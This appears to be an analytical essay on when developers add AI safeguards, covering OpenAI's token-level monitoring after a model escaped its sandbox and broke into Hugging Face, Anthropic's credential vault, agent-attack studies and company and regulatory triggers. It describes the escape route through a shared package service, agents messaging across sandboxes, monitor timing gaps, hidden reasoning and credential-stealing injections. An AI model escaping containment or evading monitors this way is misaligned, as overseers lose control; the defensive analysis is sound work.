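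The new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

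The second deadline is an important improvement because the June alert hadn't led to a pause. Staff can now stop a run without first proving that something is wrong. But the two deadlines together allow an hour, the same time the long-running model took to find a way out of its sandbox. Monitoring on this schedule can limit the damage from an escape, but preventing one still depends on the sandbox.

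OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce text or actions, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it. If monitored inference made up half of a project's computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. The 20 percent figure varies widely between kinds of work.

A monitor uses computing whenever it's on, so most of that 20 percent isn't due to acting late. OpenAI saved computing while it left those runs unmonitored. The cost model leaves out running costs, and including them would make waiting more attractive for a safeguard that a developer can switch on quickly. The developer would still have to recognize when the risk had arrived, and OpenAI recognized it too late.

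Adding the safeguards late led to the pause, the investigation and the rebuilding of research systems already in use. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Executives did not estimate how long the new procedures would delay the company's research.

On the day of the announcement, a significant amount of work was still waiting to move to the more secure systems, and the largest run remained on hold. Forlini also warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. The detectors of internal activity may also help, since they don't depend on what the model writes.

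### Which retrofits get written up

In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its MCP server already supported the protocol's new version, several days before the official release. The main software kits had stayed compatible with older versions, so users mostly didn't have to do anything. The notice is a few paragraphs long and doesn't include the hours the work took, since there is little to report when a retrofit goes well and nobody demands an explanation.

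Selective reporting can badly distort a collection of cases. Imagine 100 retrofits, of which 95 go smoothly and 5 follow a disaster. If companies describe 2 percent of the smooth ones in detail and 80 percent of the others, readers will find about two smooth cases and four disasters. Companies do describe some smooth retrofits, such as Anthropic's move of customers' credentials out of its agents' reach, but the four cases here can't show how often late safeguards go wrong. Cases where nobody ever added a safeguard are even less likely to appear, unless its absence causes visible harm.

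Companies also choose what to disclose, and almost everything known about the three OpenAI cases comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in concluding that developers should learn by deploying models. It reported improvements without giving the starting rates, and it described missed cases without saying how many cases there were in total. When OpenAI announced the new safeguards on August 18, Forlini wrote that too many details of the incident were missing to judge whether they were adequate. The warning signs from June became public eight days later. The company's admissions deserve more trust than the successes it reported, because it had little to gain from writing that safety training can wear off or that it had missed early signals.

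Even a completely candid account couldn't make the most important comparison, between adding whole-run monitoring late and building it a year earlier. OpenAI can't know what the earlier version would have cost or whether it would have covered the right runs. The company might have spent the money on monitoring chat and still left its agents unmonitored.

Outsiders can check the MCP retrofit by sending a message to a public server and seeing whether it requires a credential, but they cannot count how many of OpenAI's training runs had a monitor in June.

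## Where engineers place safeguards so that they survive redesign

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) started with programs on one laptop, and OpenAI's early controls on its long-running model checked one action at a time. Both became inadequate when something around them changed. Some engineers try to avoid this by putting early safeguards on a stable boundary, a connection within the system that stays the same while developers replace the parts on either side.

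If this works, it makes acting early much more attractive. The cost model assumed a 60 percent chance that a redesign would leave an early safeguard in the wrong place, so acting early cost 1.72. If a better position lowers that chance to 20 percent, acting early costs 1.24. Waiting costs 1.60 even for a company that is certain to follow through, so acting early is still cheaper for that company if creating the boundary costs less than 0.36.

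### Two principles from the 1970s

The advice to plan for change goes back at least to *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). Its main example is a small indexing program that reads lines of text, rotates each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

Parnas divided the same program into modules in two ways. In the first design, each step of the work was a module, and the modules shared tables in memory. In the second, one module stored the text, and the others could get a word or character from it only through a fixed set of commands. If the text later becomes too long to keep in memory, programmers have to change every module in the first design, but only the storage module in the second.

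Parnas therefore recommends first listing the decisions likely to be difficult or to change, then hiding each one inside its own module. The same list can help a developer place a safeguard. A check on the commands passed between modules should last longer than a check that depends on how one module works internally.

Engineers can easily get such a boundary slightly wrong, though. In the second design, Parnas specified that one module would deliver the rotations in a particular order. The other modules didn't need this, and it ruled out some simpler ways of building the program. Parnas called this a design error, and he made it in a program small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two.

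Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Two of them are complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, and least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the access the job requires. A developer can use Parnas's work to help find a boundary that will last, then apply these two principles there.

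Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it. Somebody soon complains if such a system wrongly refuses a request, whereas if a system permits everything except what is on a list, a gap in the list can go unnoticed for years. Furrow's message filter had this weakness because it let through anything it didn't recognize as dangerous.

Furrow's company expects to replace the model, rewrite the harness and add tools. But as long as it buys from the same supplier, that supplier has to accept each order before anything ships. The company could ask the supplier to reject orders above $500 unless the farmer has approved them. That limit would keep working as the agent changes, because it doesn't depend on how the agent decided to buy something.

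### How Anthropic moved the keys away from the agent

Anthropic used much the same approach in Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents. At first, a single container (a packaged environment with its own files and programs) held the session record, the harness and the place where Claude ran code. This was convenient because Claude could edit files directly and engineers didn't have to design connections between services. Earlier models also couldn't manage several environments at once.

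When the single container failed, the session was lost. Engineers couldn't easily tell a bug in the harness from a network fault, and because the container often held customers' data, they couldn't freely look inside. Customers who wanted Claude to work on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The container also held credentials, beside the code that Claude wrote. An attacker who stole them through a planted instruction could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers could have issued credentials with narrower permissions, but they would have had to guess what Claude couldn't do with them. Instead, they put the credentials where Claude's code couldn't reach them.

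They divided the system into three parts:

- The session log keeps a permanent record of everything that happens.
- The harness calls Claude and passes on its requests to use tools.
- The sandbox is where Claude runs code and edits files.

The harness now uses the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. Engineers can therefore replace the sandbox with a different kind of machine without rewriting the harness. If a sandbox fails, Claude receives an error message and can ask for a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new harness reads the session log and continues from the last event.

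Most credentials stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude uses a service through MCP, it sends the request to a proxy, which fetches the right credential from the vault and contacts the service, so neither Claude nor the harness handles the credential. For code repositories, the system uses the access key while it sets up the sandbox, and Claude can then fetch and submit code without handling the key.

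The new design was also faster, because a session no longer had to wait for a container it might never use. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60 percent, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90 percent. Few safeguards bring such a large commercial benefit, so other companies may find it harder to justify the same work.

The parts around the vault have since changed. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes that customers can run with outside providers. One provider's firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox, so the credentials never enter it. In a separate update, Anthropic let agents use command-line programs that need a key. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the service attaches the real key at the edge of the network for requests to addresses the customer has approved.

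The company has changed the sandboxes and the tools while keeping the keys away from the agent. This record is encouraging, but it covers only a few months, and the company hasn't published an attack test comparing the old and new designs.

Keeping a key in a vault prevents theft but not misuse. If a planted instruction leads Furrow to order a truckload of pesticide, the proxy will attach the right credential and send the order. The company still needs to limit which orders can go through.

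The safeguards in Managed Agents also came late, since the engineers found these boundaries by running a system that lacked them. A company building its first agent may not yet know where its boundaries are, but it can still keep credentials away from code the model writes, because that precaution doesn't depend on the rest of the design.

### What a safeguard assumes about the model

The context resets in Anthropic's harness became useless because they made up for a weakness that the next model didn't have. A better model doesn't make the vault unnecessary, because the vault doesn't make up for a weakness in Claude. This contrast suggests testing any early safeguard by asking whether it assumes the model can't do something. If it does, the developer should expect to revisit it with every new model.

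A failed assumption does more damage in a safeguard than in a performance aid. When the context resets became unnecessary, they only limited the model's performance. If a narrow credential allows more than its designers thought, the system will lose that protection while still appearing to work normally.

No safeguard passes this test completely:

| Safeguard | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A credential with narrow permissions | The model can't do serious harm with the actions still allowed |
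| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning | The model can't do the harmful part without writing about it |
| Credentials in a vault | The model can't break out of the sandbox or into the vault |
| A purchase limit at the supplier | The model can't break into the supplier's systems or obtain a false approval |

The vault and the purchase limit depend mostly on people and on ordinary software that engineers can inspect and repair. The narrow credential and the monitor depend more directly on the model's abilities, which may change with further training. But models are getting better at hacking, so a developer can't assume the sandbox will keep containing them either.

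Anthropic advises developers to keep asking what their harness no longer needs to do. This makes sense for performance aids, but a team should check why each safeguard exists before removing it. For example, the fact that a model has never tried to steal a credential is a poor reason to move credentials back into the sandbox.

The company suggests dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent does everything through a general command line, the harness receives only a string of text, whether the agent is reading a file or deleting a database. A dedicated tool for placing orders has separate fields for the product, quantity and price, so the harness can check them, record them or ask the user to confirm.

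Anthropic thinks developers should also reconsider their use of dedicated tools as models improve. Claude Code, its programming agent, has a mode in which a second Claude reads each command and judges whether it is safe. This reduces the need for dedicated tools, but it depends on the second model's ability to recognize unsafe commands. Anthropic recommends the mode only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, and still considers dedicated tools useful when the stakes are high.

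### Eleven attacks and one escape

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, makes the general case for safeguards outside the model. It argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and that separate software should check every action against a set of rules before it happens.

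The researchers reviewed eleven real attacks on AI agents and matched them with the security principles that the products had violated. In all eleven, information could flow somewhere it shouldn't have gone. They list excessive access as a cause in six cases and incomplete checking in three. In two, untrusted material changed a part of the system that should have been protected, and two others exploited human mistakes. (Many of the attacks involved more than one problem.)

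This is good evidence that familiar security failures occur in agents, but weaker evidence that the old principles would have prevented these attacks, because nobody rebuilt the eleven products and attacked them again. The problem common to all eleven is among the hardest to fix in an agent. Ordinary software can label secret data and track where it goes, but a language model mixes everything it reads. The cautious solution is to give each output the labels of all the inputs. Before long, everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help decide what the agent may send.

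In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried 16 attacks on four open-source assistants that can read a user's files and send messages. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the most popular of the four. Eleven still worked against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper without changing the agent itself.

The wrapper stopped four of the five attacks that tested sandboxing, including attempts to harvest credentials and overwrite the agent's own code. It also blocked unapproved web requests. It didn't stop one user from obtaining another user's data, because both users' sessions were inside the wrapper, and a boundary around the whole agent can do little to prevent harm that occurs entirely within it.

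The researchers describe retrofitting security into an existing agent as "difficult and error-prone", which is why some developers prefer a wrapper. IronClaw, which its developers rewrote with security as a main goal, was vulnerable to seven attacks, where an attack counted as successful if it worked once in three tries. Four others didn't apply because it lacked the features they target. Most of the attacks on IronClaw also worked with two other models, so the weaknesses were mainly in the surrounding software.

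A more basic objection is that a capable model will eventually break through any outer safeguard. OpenAI's agents broke through theirs in 2026, when they left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents used a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI had restricted their direct connections, but this service could make internet requests for them. It also let agents in separate sandboxes exchange messages.

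Saltzer and Schroeder warned in the 1970s that any mechanism shared by several users could become a path for information between them. The newer paper answers the objection by arguing that OpenAI's boundary was incomplete and that boundaries can still be useful. That is fair, but defenders can say the same after almost any break-in, and they have to find every gap before a capable agent finds one.

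The better argument for outer safeguards is that repairs to them last longer. Once engineers close a path, it stays closed when they replace the model, as long as nobody changes the rules or the software that enforces them. Training offers no similar assurance. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 contrary examples were enough to undo most of what a model had learned about following its charter.

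### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

Outer checks are useful only if developers can express enough of their rules in code. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records agent to see which ones ordinary code could enforce without a language model's judgment.

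Code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline rules, 17 of the 18 car rules and 34 of the 57 medical rules, or 74 percent altogether. All but five of these 93 rules needed only simple checks. Before an agent cancels a ticket, for example, the code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

The researchers then ran the agents with and without such checks. All the agents had the full rules in their instructions either way.

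| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the agents couldn't break these rules because the code rejected any call that violated them. They also completed more tasks, although only the gains for the car and medical agents were large enough to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that the error messages helped by showing an agent why a call had failed, so it could look for a permitted way to finish the job.

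The two airline rows resemble a small redesign in which a developer replaces the model but keeps the tools. Without the checks, the newer model broke far fewer rules than the older one, but it still broke a rule in a fifth of the runs. The same checks stopped both models' violations, as a developer would hope from a safeguard on a stable boundary.

The medical test also gives some support to Anthropic's advice about dedicated tools. When the agent could send general web requests, it broke an enforceable rule in 39 percent of runs. With eight dedicated tools and no added checks, this fell to 23 percent, but the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks (59 percent instead of 64). When users tried to make the agent break a rule, it did so in 62 percent of runs even with the dedicated tools.

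The 74 percent figure comes from a small, rather favorable sample. All three agents do narrow jobs, and language models wrote the medical rules. The researchers also implemented only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules, mostly because the others required medical expertise, such as knowing the right unit for each drug's dose. The rules don't all matter equally, so the remaining 26 percent could include the ones that prevent the worst harm.

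### When the boundary moves

The first difficulty with this approach is that agents don't have well-defined layers yet. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain that an ordinary computer has layers, such as hardware, the operating system and programs, and that engineers can enforce rules between them. An agent, however, turns a plain-language request almost directly into actions. Several of these researchers also worked on the later paper about the eleven attacks, so the objection comes from people who favor outer safeguards.

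Some AI agents use websites by clicking and typing. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a project that puts the rules for such an agent on the messages its browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a message before the website can act, and that message shows what the agent is trying to do more clearly than a click does. A rule about particular clicks fails when the website moves a button, while a rule against "harmful purchases" survives that change but can't be reliably applied to a click by software.

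A boundary can also lose its importance after developers have built safeguards on it. Researchers once assumed that agents would use almost all of their tools through MCP, which made it a natural place for security rules. But agents increasingly connect to tools directly, as Pirch and colleagues point out. A check on MCP traffic may still work as designed but miss most of what the agent does.

The same could happen to Furrow's purchase limit. If the agent learns to buy from any online shop, a limit at one supplier won't cover most of its orders. The company could move the limit to the farm's payment card, where it would apply at every shop that takes the card. But the bank would see only the shop's name and the amount, so it couldn't distinguish $400 of seed from $400 of something dangerous. A safeguard farther from the agent may survive more redesigns, but it often has less information for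 judging an action.

Furrow's company could therefore use both safeguards. The card limit would cap the total loss and would rarely need to change. The ordering tool could check the product and quantity, and the company would review that check whenever it added a new way to buy things.

### When nobody can write the exact rule

Code needs precise rules, and developers often haven't written any. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security and found that 61 percent gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24 percent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The few tests with checkable rules for a whole agent, rather than a single task, all covered agents with narrow jobs.

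A developer can sometimes make a vague rule precise, but only by changing it. The airline's agent wasn't supposed to offer compensation unless a customer explicitly asked for it. The researchers suggest that code could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who asks for "something for my trouble" would get nothing.

The right permissions can also change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on an issue in a software project, which only needs permission to write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different access. The system could erase the agent's working memory and calculate new permissions from the latest request, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the memory,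 text from a stranger in it may influence the new permissions.

Asking the user to decide isn't a complete solution. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control what an agent may do. They found none that fully combined low effort for users, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement of those rules. The five commercial agents they tried tended either to ask for approval very often or to use an AI reviewer that users could hardly inspect or control. Frequent requests are risky because people who feel overwhelmed by them often grant too much access.

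This makes some rules easier to time than others. Furrow's company can write an exact spending limit before it knows much about the finished agent, but it needs to know what customers normally buy before it can write an exact rule for suspicious combinations of farm chemicals. It could start by requiring approval for every chemical purchase and relax the rule as it learns. That would annoy farmers at first, but the company can notice and correct too many refusals more easily than an order that shouldn't have gone through.

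### What still has to be trained in

A permission check can't prevent harm that consists entirely of words. If someone asks Furrow how to make a poison, the agent can answer without opening a file, spending money or using a credential. A chatbot can also give a dangerous answer to someone in distress without doing any of these things. A filter can check the answer before the user sees it, but it usually relies on a trained model to judge the meaning. A filter separate from the main model adds a useful second layer, though the developer still has to test it after each redesign.

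Hong and colleagues found that their code-based checks couldn't enforce rules about the agent's tone, rules against inventing information, some step-by-step procedures, or rules that require common sense. A developer can turn some procedures into code by dividing the agent's work into fixed stages, but that means redesigning the agent. For the other rules, the developer has to rely mainly on training and have another model check the results where mistakes would be serious.

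Judgment about intentions has to be trained in too. A customer could make ten purchases that are each legal and below the spending limit but together provide the ingredients for a bomb. Code can add up the quantities if somebody has thought of that combination. Otherwise, the agent has to recognize that something is wrong and stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explicitly excludes deception within models from its scope, and an outer check can't make a model honest about its reasons for a permitted action.

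Models with downloadable weights need the most built-in protection, because whoever runs a copy also controls the harness and can remove every outer check. The remaining safeguards are the developer's filtering of the training data and the behavior it trained into the model, and determined users can undo much of that with fine-tuning. If those protections aren't enough for a particular danger, the developer can keep the weights private so that its outer safeguards stay in place.

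## Company and government rules that set when a safeguard is due

A developer may know where a safeguard belongs and still keep putting it off. Some companies and regulators try to prevent this with a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that makes the safeguard due. The trigger can be an ability that testers measure in the model or a planned change to the product. If a safeguard takes years to build, someone has to work out when to start by counting backward from the date it may be needed. A company can also pause part of its work until the safeguards are ready.

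### Measured ability: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sorts models by what they could do in areas such as biology and hacking. A capability is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open up entirely new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The earlier date makes sense because a model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even before release.

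OpenAI first applied the Critical rule on August 7, 2026, when it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests.

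On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the suspicion that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation, it would have developed Astra under the old rules for another 25 days.

But that trigger didn't cover the model that broke into Hugging Face that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra wasn't involved. Another unreleased model was responsible, and since Astra is the first model OpenAI has designated Critical, the other model hadn't reached the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools in any model at least as capable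 as its Sol model. That condition is much easier to meet and doesn't depend on anyone proving that a model is dangerous.

The framework also leaves a lot to judgment. A test result determines when OpenAI has to assess its safeguards, but people decide whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership, which also wants to release the model, makes the final decision.

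### Acting before the test is conclusive

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, stronger protections became due when a model reached a danger threshold, or when Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. In May 2025, the company activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them.

Anthropic had run all earlier models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger defenses against both misuse and theft, enough to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state.

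Anthropic switched the protections on before it knew whether the model needed them, mostly for practical reasons. Testing for dangerous abilities is hard, and it takes longer as a model gets closer to the threshold. Acting early let the company release the model while it kept testing, and learn from running the safeguards.

The cost of each mistake points the same way. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost 1 unit, in computing and in refusals that annoy honest biologists, while missing safeguards cost 10 if the model turns out to be dangerous. The company should then act whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 1 in 10. A rule that waits for proof would have it act only near certainty. (The numbers are invented, and the real loss could be far larger.)

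The trigger also worked because Anthropic had started building the safeguards earlier and used the trigger only to decide when to switch them on. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require ASL-3, but the company began the work because it expected near-future models to come closer to the threshold.

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include a safeguard that can go in early, a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying out a terabyte takes more than 11 days. The limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it should still work with the next model unless the weights become much smaller.

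### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new approach as more flexible.

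Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. It also includes industry-wide recommendations and a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the change as a move from specific commitments to aspirational goals.

This is a large change for the timing of safeguards. Under the old policy, a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the work. A Risk Report can show that a safeguard is late, which may embarrass the company into finishing it, but training can continue in the meantime. How well this works depends on whether the company reports candidly and whether anyone outside it can act on the reports.

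### Lead time: the SL5 standard

A rule that makes a safeguard due when a model reaches a certain ability is useful only if the company can then finish the safeguard before the danger arrives. OpenAI could add monitoring to Astra within weeks, but nobody can construct a secure building that fast, so the standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) starts with the work that takes longest.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, a version of the US government's general catalog of security controls adapted to one purpose. The first version has 43 controls in 10 families. They cover staff, buildings and hardware, because SL5 has to withstand both insiders and break-ins, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Hiring and vetting a trusted workforce takes time, so a company has to start before a spy agency takes an interest in its model.

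The SL5 Task Force (2026) treats SL5 as an option to keep open, so a lab can find its latest starting date by counting backward from the day it may need that protection. If a lab wants SL5 in January 2029 and activation takes six months, which is the task force's target, it has to decide by July 2028 and have the building ready by then. If construction takes two years, an illustrative figure, the work had to start by July 2026. A lab that started in December 2026 would be five months late, even though it wouldn't have to decide whether to activate SL5 for another year and a half.

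Faster AI progress makes it harder to set when a safeguard is due. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Safeguards still take as long to build, so a lab that starts building one when its models reach a certain ability would have to set that trigger about twice as far below the danger level as before.

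The preparation costs money whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose, using invented prices, that a data center costs $10 billion and making it ready for SL5 adds 5 percent, or $500 million. If retrofitting the building later would cost $2 billion, preparing now would be worth it when the chance of needing SL5 is above 25 percent. If a retrofit would come too late to matter, the lab has to weigh the $500 million against the harm from a stolen model, which is much harder to price.

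Working at this level of security is also inconvenient. The secure data centers that RAND proposes have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that these constraints limit their general use. A company that rewrites its harness every week would find it very hard to work with fixed software, and might build the secure site and then avoid using it.

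Some of the work is outside a company's control. Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps that may eventually need government involvement. The US government has begun to look at the subject. In July 2026, the standards agency NIST (2026) put SL5 on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centers and published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, but neither is close to being a requirement.

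A lead-time rule sets when to start preparing a safeguard but not when to switch it on, which is its main weakness. A lab could build everything SL5 needs and still hesitate for years to activate it, so the lab also needs a trigger for activation. The Institute for Security and Technology writes that many people expect artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level ability, within one to three years. If they are right, the target date of 2028 or 2029 may also be too late.

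### Planned change: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule that fits a changing system more directly, because it covers changes to the product. Makers of many medical devices need FDA authorization before selling them, and a significant change normally requires a new authorization. This is awkward for makers who keep retraining their software. A predetermined change control plan lets them get future changes approved in advance, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

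According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan has to describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. The guidance also covers labeling and explains when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The FDA issued the guidance in December 2024 and again in August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that the December version differed little from the draft, except that it extended the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

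Imagine a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its maker expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner, so the plan allows retraining on images from that scanner. After each retraining, the program must find at least 95 percent of strokes in a set of scans it has never seen, and it must do no worse on the old scanners. If it passes, the maker can install the update; otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. Adding tumor diagnosis would fall outside the plan, so the maker would have to apply again.

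In February 2020, before the guidance came out, the FDA authorized software that uses AI to guide people taking ultrasound images of the heart, and the maker had included a change control plan. The authorization shows that a company can write such a plan and get it approved, but not whether devices with plans are safer after several updates.

Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable by itself. An approved plan is more binding because it is part of the device's authorization.

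A rule like this could have caught Furrow's misplaced message filter. A change plan could have listed "the assistant remembers earlier chats", with a test in which someone spreads a dangerous request over six weeks. The company would only have needed to admit that memory might affect the filter, without predicting exactly how the filter would fail.

The method works less well for products that can change in almost any way. A stroke detector has one job and a correct answer for every scan, but a general agent can start using a new website or tool in the middle of a task, and nobody can list those in advance. Changes that each fit the plan can also add up to a very different product. If Furrow runs on another company's model, Furrow's maker may not hear about every update to that model.

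OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a similar rule for training, with structured safety documentation required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organized, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation. The requirement would apply whatever the ability tests had found, so it could cover a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework.

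### A pause: Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general halt to AI development but argues for slowing down.

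Anthropic stopped only part of its work, as OpenAI did in its two-week pause that August. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects. If they stay for only those six weeks, their work will add up to nearly 12 person-years. Microsoft's security push in 2002 took about 1,400 person-years, though it covered all of Windows.

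In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay slows the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company loses far less than six weeks of progress because most research continues while pretraining is paused.

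Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement. Lifland gives these median estimates of the delay if companies kept to such a rule throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
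|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

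These criticisms are fair if the purpose is to slow AI down, but the delay looks better as a way of timing safeguards. Better protection for the weights is most useful if it is ready before there are new weights to steal, and in the training experiments, some safeguards worked best when they were in place before pretraining ended. An estimate of days lost can't measure the benefit of having safeguards ready in time, and the size of that benefit depends on what Anthropic finishes by January.

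Outsiders can't easily judge that, because Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its computers for post-training anyway. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. They could check this if the company lets them publish what they find.

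A company that pauses alone can also lose ground to its competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, though the price may have moved for other reasons.

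### Deadlines that companies can move

The best argument for triggers is that they set a final deadline, which O'Donoghue and Rabin's procrastinator had and most safeguards lack. Once Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken a public promise. The same pressure got work on Astra's safeguards moving in August.

But a company can move a deadline it set for itself, and it is most tempted to do so when the deadline arrives, because a finished model is then ready to earn money. If a company honors its triggers nine times in ten and drops the safeguard the tenth time, the cost model's figure for waiting is 1.95, compared with 1.72 for acting early. A trigger therefore has to be very reliable to justify postponing the work.

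Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, and that version narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop. So the company met its deadline partly by making the requirement easier. It dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 and had revised the policy four more times by July 8. Some of those revisions may have tightened the policy, but changes every few weeks make it hard for outsiders to rely on.

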